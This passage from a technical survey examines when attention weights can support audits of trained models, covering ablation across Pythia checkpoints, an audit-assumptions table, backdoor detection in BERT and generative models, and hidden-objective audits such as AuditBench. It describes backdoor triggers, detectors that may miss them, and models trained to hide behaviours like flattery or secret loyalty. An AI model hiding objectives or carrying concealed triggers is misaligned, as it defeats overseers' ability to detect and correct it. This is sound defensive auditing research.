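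Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the annotations, which averaged fewer than two words on GFBF and more than four on MPQA. Their formula supports this explanation. If annotators mark four words but only one is decisive, a model that gives the decisive word 0.85 and the others 0.05 each incurs a penalty of 0.90, before multiplying by 0.3. Spreading the attention evenly incurs no penalty, so the training pushes attention away from the decisive word. The faithfulness test also checks for only one influential word, which suits short annotations better than long ones.

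### Following attention and ablation through checkpoints

Researchers who can't repeat a model's training can still examine its published checkpoints. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this with Pythia models, using ambiguous nouns such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's vectors for the two uses and checked how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings are. By the end of training, the distances explained 15% of the variation in ratings for the 14-million-parameter model and 52% for the 410-million-parameter one.

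In the smaller model, this score rose sharply between about steps 1,000 and 2,000. Around the same time, two heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly from the noun to the word before it. For one of them, the average attention weight on "marinated" and similar words reached 0.76. But when Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" before the noun, that head attended mainly to "of", so much of its apparent attention to meaning was attention to the previous word. The other head still attended to the informative word.

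They then set each chosen head's query and key matrices to zero at every checkpoint. This stops the head from choosing positions by their content but leaves its value matrix alone. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

In the smaller model, the attention and ablation results largely agreed. Disabling the two heads' selection of positions reduced the score by 0.03 more than the controls did, a difference of about a fifth of the intact model's score. One head mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, which matched the timing of their attention. Rivière and Trott call such a change "passing the baton".

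In the larger model, several heads still attended to the informative word at the end of training, even when it was a verb or stood further away. Yet ablating the six most consistent heads had an effect about 30 times smaller than in the smaller model. In the later layers, the effect differed from the controls only at step 1,000. By the end of training, the model could apparently get the information by other routes. The heads that looked most like a general-purpose mechanism for resolving ambiguity therefore did not have the largest measured effects.

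Rivière and Trott followed nine more training runs of the smaller model. All improved at similar steps, but the head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. They would have missed this difference if they had tracked the same numbered head across seeds.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) applies a similar design to three types of model with about a billion parameters each, removing heads in groups. When at least 70% of heads are attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token, sorting heads by their strongest pattern puts the sinks ahead of the heads of interest. To avoid this, the paper selects every head whose attention to the relevant position exceeds a set threshold.

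None of these ablations shows whether the small Pythia model needed its two heads in order to learn. An experimenter could test this by starting a new run with those heads' query and key matrices fixed at their earliest values and checking whether the score still rises or a different head takes over.

### Cost and scale

A training intervention requires a new training run for each condition and seed. Comparing two rewards, with attention either free to change or held fixed, gives four conditions, which takes 20 runs with five seeds per condition. Ablating trained models requires only forward passes, which process inputs without updating the model's weights.

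Singh and colleagues could run many conditions because an ordinary run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They estimate that clamped training takes about three times as much computation per iteration as measuring checkpoints, but clamped networks often need fewer iterations. Chen and colleagues had to train BERT from scratch for each setting and seed, on a node of powerful graphics processors, and run a grammar parser over Wikipedia to build the loss term. Outsiders can't repeat the training of most commercial models, because developers often keep the training data secret even when they publish the parameters.

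Short training runs could reduce the compute needed. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, so an experiment on their formation could stop soon afterwards. It would show how an intervention affects when the heads form, but not how it affects the fully trained model.

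## What an audit must assume before it relies on attention

An auditor usually judges claims about a model that someone else built. A claim based on attention weights also depends on assumptions that the weights alone can't confirm. The table lists nine of these assumptions, each with a check and the result that would count against it.

| Assumption | Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
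| The weights come from the deployed model | Compare the audited copy's outputs with the deployed model's, and rebuild a head's output from its weights and values | The outputs differ by more than rounding error |
| The auditor chose the layer, head and averaging in advance | Write a dated plan before looking at any weights | The finding disappears on new inputs or with another reasonable choice |
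| A position still stands for its word | Change the word and see how much the vector at its position changes | Changing a different word affects the vector as much |
| Weight tracks contribution | Multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to | A position with a high weight adds almost nothing |
| Both models saw identical inputs | Run both on the same recorded inputs | The difference in attention shrinks or vanishes |
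| The auditor knows how much seeds vary | Train several networks with each recipe | Networks from one recipe differ as much as networks from two |
| A reference model exists | Obtain the earlier checkpoint, or a model trained without the reward term | The reference model already has the pattern |
| An intervention confirms the reading | Change the weights, and make an equally large change elsewhere for comparison | Behaviour stays the same, or both changes do similar damage |
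| Nobody trained the attention to look right | Search the training objective for terms that act on attention | Training rewarded the pattern directly |

Which rows of the table apply depends on the claim. An explanation of one output involves a single model, so the rows about identical inputs, seeds and a reference model don't apply. A training claim requires those rows, but it doesn't require an intervention on the weights if the auditor says only that attention changed, not that the change matters. A mediation claim requires every row.

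Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that developers can make a model's attention misleading. Attention can also become misleading unintentionally, as it did when Zhong and colleagues trained it on human labels. When an outside auditor can't see the training code, which is often the case, interventions are the better safeguard because they test what the weights do, regardless of how they were produced.

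### Getting hold of the weights

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that takes and returns text. Auditors outside the company can't read attention weights through it, so they can't run most of the checks. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors also need access to a model's internals and to information about its training, and they discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code, but it gives private auditors no right of access.

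A developer could give the auditor a log of the attention weights, but the auditor would then have to trust the log. It is safer for the auditor to run their own code on the developer's machines. The auditor should still compare some outputs with those of the public service, since the developer may deploy a compressed copy of the model or add instructions that users don't see.

Even an auditor who has the model's files may find no stored attention weights. For an input of 100,000 tokens, one head's table of attention weights has 10 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention avoids storing this table by working through the input in small blocks, adding each block's result to a running total, and discarding the weights.

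The auditor can rebuild the weights from the queries and keys, as Benabdelouahad and colleagues did for their driving agents. They checked that the shares of their five input categories summed to 1 at all 3,676 steps. This confirms that the categories covered every token, but not that the rebuilt weights are correct, because weights computed from the wrong keys would also sum to 1. A stricter check is to multiply the rebuilt weights by the values and compare the result with the head's actual output.

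Some newer models, such as DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp (2025), use sparse attention, in which a separate component first selects a limited number of earlier tokens and the head computes weights only for those. All other tokens get a weight of exactly zero. If training changes the selection, a token can disappear from the heat map even though the query and its key would still give it a high score. The auditor therefore has to log the selection as well as the weights.

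Linear attention is a bigger departure. In its simplest form, it leaves out softmax, and the output at position *i* is

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\Bigl(\sum_{j\le i}v_j\,k_j^{\top}\Bigr)q_i$$

Linear attention can produce the same output without storing a separate weight for each earlier token, by keeping one running matrix and adding a term to it for each new token. An auditor can still compute the coefficients *q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>*, but for three tokens they might be 2, −1 and 0.5, so a heat map that treats them as shares of a total would be wrong. Some versions also fade or overwrite what earlier tokens added, which changes the coefficients again. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses linear attention in three of every four layers, so a heat map of its ordinary attention layers leaves out most of the layers where tokens exchange information.

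### Choices that can create a finding

BERT has 144 attention heads. Suppose an auditor compares two versions trained with different recipes, head by head, and accepts any difference that is significant at the 5% level. Even if the recipes had no effect on attention, about seven heads would pass, and one of them would probably have a pattern that fits the auditor's explanation. An auditor who has no hypothesis about a particular head can explore on half of the inputs, write down what to look for, and test for it on the other half.

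When a word is split into several tokens, an audit must also choose how to combine their attention weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attention analysis of a Llama 2 model with a hidden trigger word, "CalatheaOrnata". The tokenizer splits this word into seven tokens (Cal, at, he, a, Or, n, ata), which the analysts had to recombine. If each token received a weight of 0.05, the word's total would be 0.35, but a heat map by token would make it look less important than an ordinary single-token word with a weight of 0.20.

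A heat map can look sensible even when the model has learned nothing useful. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a test in which Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers on random labels. Most of the saliency methods produced maps much like those for a properly trained network. Only two methods fully passed both this test and a related one with randomised parameters. Auditors can run a similar test on attention by drawing the heat map for an untrained copy of the model. If viewers find that map just as convincing, the network's design or the input's layout may be producing the pattern.

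Chaszczewicz notes that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) objected to the early tests of attention because the tests all used one type of language task, and that they found attention more explanatory on other types. Chaszczewicz concludes that attention is not guaranteed to be explanatory on every task. A successful intervention on someone else's text classifier therefore can't replace one on the system under audit.

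### Finding backdoors

Attention has worked well as a sign of tampering. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained many BERT models to classify reviews, some with backdoors and some without. One backdoored model correctly classified a review that began "Brilliant over-acting" as positive, but classified it as negative when the trigger "Entirely" was added at the start.

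They looked for heads that concentrate on a single token. In a text of *n* tokens, a head is focused on token *t* if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\,t=\arg\max_j A_{i,j}\Bigr]>\alpha$$

The bracket counts 1 for each position *i* that gives *t* its largest weight, so seven such positions in a ten-token text give a share of 0.7. The researchers choose the threshold *α*, and the head must pass it in enough sentences. When a trigger appeared, many focused heads in the backdoored models shifted their focus to it. This rarely happened in clean models, and the difference was largest for heads that normally focus on punctuation or separator tokens.

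| | IMDb | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models in which such a head switched | 86% | 80% | 93% | 89% |
| Clean models in which such a head switched | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the attention-based detector | 97% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Accuracy of the best rival detector | 69% | 67% | 68% | 73% |
| Accuracy on triggered reviews gained by removing the switching heads (points) | 31 | 23 | 32 | 22 |

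The first two rows use the real triggers, which an auditor wouldn't know, so the detector searches for them. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into clean reviews and keeps any word that flips at least 90% of the predictions. It also joins the most promising words into phrases. If a head shifts its attention to one of these candidates, the detector reports a backdoor.

These results are strong, and the comparison covers many models, so one unusual seed can't explain them. But the test was somewhat easy. Lyu and colleagues took their word and phrase triggers from a published list of neutral words, and the detector's search list appears to come from the same source. An attacker could choose an invented word instead. Three of the four competing methods were designed for images. The detector also screens candidates by their effect on predictions before using attention, and running that screen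 alone would show how much attention adds.

The study's intervention, removing the switching heads, supports only a limited conclusion. The IMDb models misclassified about 97% of triggered reviews before the removal, and a gain of 31 points still leaves about two-thirds misclassified, so much of the backdoor works through other parts of the model. The removal also blocked the bypass around each head, so it was more drastic than an ordinary ablation. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers would show how much of the gain is specific to the switching heads.

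Lyu and colleagues warn that their detector may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents a later detector that covers a wider range of tasks and examines the model's output scores instead of its attention.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses attention to help detect backdoors in models that generate text. When a trigger is present, a backdoored model tends to process the trigger's tokens separately from the rest of the prompt, and its attention heat map forms two triangles. The scanner combines this sign with two others: triggers make the output much more predictable, and incomplete triggers often work too. It first gets the model to reproduce memorised training text, then scores suspicious fragments of that text as possible triggers.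 Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends it as one defence among several.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about once in 18 attempts. The step that relies on memorised text may not suit every backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 texts sampled from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter had anything to do with it.

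Some backdoors may not look abnormal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output to another language. The trigger activated heads that the models already use for that language, so a detector that looks for unusual components could miss it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) also studied triggers that make a model switch languages. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features from the attention layers identified prompts with a trigger almost perfectly, but removing those features rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Removing or activating features from the residual stream worked more often. A part of a model can therefore be very good for detecting a behaviour without being useful for controlling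 it.

A detector is often enough to find backdoors. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the attention causes the behaviour, because they can test a candidate trigger by typing it in. This test isn't available when a reward has changed how an agent drives, because there is no trigger to type in.

### Standards for explaining a change

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining two versions of a model separately and comparing the explanations doesn't show why the behaviour changed, so an auditor has to explain the change itself. They propose ten requirements for doing so and consider which an auditor can meet with access to text alone.

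| Requirement | With text-only access |
|---|---|
| Measure both versions in the same way | Possible |
| Locate the change inside the model | Only by type of input |
| Link the internal difference to the change in behaviour | Only roughly, from inputs and outputs |
| Show that the result survives rewording and repetition | Possible |
| Separate the effect of this training from the effect of any training | Needs a control model from the developer |
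| Test the cause by intervening | Only by changing prompts and context |
| Identify a way to reverse the change | Only external ones, such as filters |
| Find out when the explanation first held | Needs intermediate checkpoints |
| Keep records of data, settings and models | Partly possible |
| State clearly which findings are correlations | Possible |

As an example, they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on bad medical advice. They tested it on 93 descriptions of urgent symptoms and counted how often it told the user to get immediate help. As a placebo, they fine-tuned another copy the same way on correct medical advice. They also patched both fine-tuned models, replacing their internal vectors after layer 22 of 24 with the original model's.

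| Model | Answers that recommend urgent care | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 29.0% |
| Trained on bad advice | 10 | 10.8% |
| Trained on correct advice | 34 | 36.6% |
| Trained on bad advice, patched | 21 | 22.6% |
| Trained on correct advice, patched | 26 | 28.0% |

The bad advice itself is the likely cause of the fall from 29.0% to 10.8%. If fine-tuning on any medical text had this effect, the placebo model, which was fine-tuned on correct advice, would also have become less likely to recommend urgent care, and it didn't. Three fine-tuning runs with different seeds gave similar results.

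The patch restored 11 of the 17 lost recommendations, about 65%, although the 95% interval ranges from about a tenth of the loss to all of it. Patching in the other direction lowered the original model's rate to 10.8%, reproducing the full shift. Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that layer 22 is causally involved in the shift and that the effect is specific to the bad advice.

That conclusion is too strong because the running sum after layer 22 holds everything the first 22 layers have added, so exchanging it tests nearly the whole network at once. A similar exchange after layer 3 had no significant effect, which suggests only that most of the change arises somewhere between those two points. The placebo result isn't good evidence of specificity either. Patching moved that model's rate from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the original's 29.0%, as one would expect if the patch makes any copy behave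 more like the original. Exchanging what a single layer adds, or a single head's attention pattern, would locate the change more precisely.

The example also shows why it helps to compare saliency maps from before and after fine-tuning. In one prompt, a gradient-based map of the fine-tuned model gave the most weight to "headache", so an auditor who had only that model would have picked the wrong word. Subtracting the original model's map showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most.

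A second experiment examined only the text output of Llama-3.1-8B. When Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to each description, the original model recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the model trained on bad advice hardly reacted. A placebo model, fine-tuned on creative writing, hardly reacted either, so the weak reaction can't be attributed to the bad advice specifically. Comparing attention before and after fine-tuning without a placebo could lead to the same error, since some heads may shift under any further training.

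Ciaperoni and colleagues put the evidence for Qwen2.5-0.5B into a "transition report", a document that a developer could write before releasing an update. It records the models, the change in behaviour, the tests and controls, and what remains unknown. Here, nobody had examined intermediate checkpoints to find out when the change occurred. The report links its evidence to provisions of the EU AI Act on substantial modifications (Article 3(23)), record-keeping (Article 12) and serious incidents (Article 73). Article 3(23) sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, and they stress that such a report doesn't establish compliance. None of these articles requires attention weights. A developer who includes them in an account of an incident should label them as correlational evidence unless an intervention supports them.

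### Tools that found hidden behaviour

Auditors sometimes have to find out what training did to a model without a specific claim to test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model, and it failed. Four teams are too few to say which kind of access explains the different results.

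In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained each model not to disclose its behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if at least one was right.

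The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with its best tool. With that tool, a second language model writes many opening passages, and the target model continues them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Marks and colleagues had also used the basic technique, but without the second model to supply varied passages, it was no better than conversation.

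Tools that read or change the model's internal vectors helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which steers the model towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

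None of the tools in *AuditBench* reads attention weights, so its results don't show how well attention would work, but they do suggest how to test it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise, or failed to turn into a correct guess. An attention map that experts can interpret when they already know the answer might fail in the same way. A fair test would be to give investigators attention maps for models with unknown behaviours and count how many more behaviours they identify than they do without the maps.

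### Auditing one sentence

Suppose a developer gives an auditor the penalised driving agent with the claim that "the near-collision penalty made this agent watch other cars". The auditor first has to decide what the claim means. "Made" is a claim about the effect of training. "Watch" may mean only that the weights on cars are higher, or it may mean that the agent uses information from those positions. The experiment can't establish what the penalty did to "this agent", because repeated training shows what a penalty usually does, not what it did in one run. The auditor can instead test whether adding the penalty, and changing nothing else, raises the average attention that trained agents give to other road users in the same scenes.

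The agents that Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied suit such an audit. Their inputs exchange no information before the first attention layer, so each position still represents its own part of the scene. Each car takes up five tokens, one for each of five moments, and the auditor can add up their weights. The reward terms score driving, not attention. The auditor can rebuild the weights and check them against the layer's real output, as described above.

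Next, the auditor decides what to measure. The published figures are averages over heads and 16 query vectors, so the whole 1.4-point difference between the agents could come from a single query vector whose attention to other road users differs by 22 percentage points. The plan should therefore include the result for each query vector, along with the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply. It should also specify when the agent is supposed to watch. In the 16 drives where the penalised agent's attention followed danger most closely, its attention to other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. In the plain agent it rose from 2.5% to 4.6%, a slightly larger proportional increase. If "watch" means paying more attention as danger rises, the penalty may have added little.

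The auditor can give both agents identical inputs by letting the recorded human driver control the car for the whole drive while each network computes its attention weights without acting.

The training comparison costs the most. The published agents differ by three reward terms and have one seed each, so the auditor needs new ones:

- five agents with the plain reward
- five with the plain reward plus the near-collision penalty
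- five with the plain reward plus a placebo term of similar average size that has nothing to do with other cars, such as a penalty for sharp steering

The placebo matters because any extra term makes the navigation terms a smaller part of the reward, and that alone might shift attention from the route to other road users. Five agents per reward are enough for the permutation test described earlier to detect a clear separation.

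The auditor then tests the stronger meaning of "watch" with an intervention. In the penalised agents, the auditor lowers the weights on other road users from 5.6% to the plain agents' 4.2%, rescales the rest, and measures the gap to the car ahead. This multiplies every other weight by only about 1.015, so it is unlikely to cause general damage. For comparison, the auditor moves the same 1.4 percentage points away from road geometry instead. The auditor also raises the plain agents' weights on other road users to 5.6%, for the same reason that cross-model patching needs both directions.

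| Result | Sentence the auditor can sign |
|---|---|
| The penalty raises attention more than the placebo does, and undoing the rise shortens the gap | The penalty makes agents attend more to other road users, and part of their longer gap depends on this |
| The penalty raises attention more than the placebo does, but neither edit changes the gap | The penalty makes agents attend more to other road users, with no sign that this affects the gap |
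| The placebo raises attention just as much | Adding a reward term shifts attention, whether or not the term concerns near-collisions |
| The three groups overlap | This agent attends more to other road users than that one does, for unknown reasons |

If the agents attend more but the gap doesn't depend on the extra attention, the developer should not count the heavier weights as a safety feature. From the published results alone, the auditor could sign off on only the last sentence.
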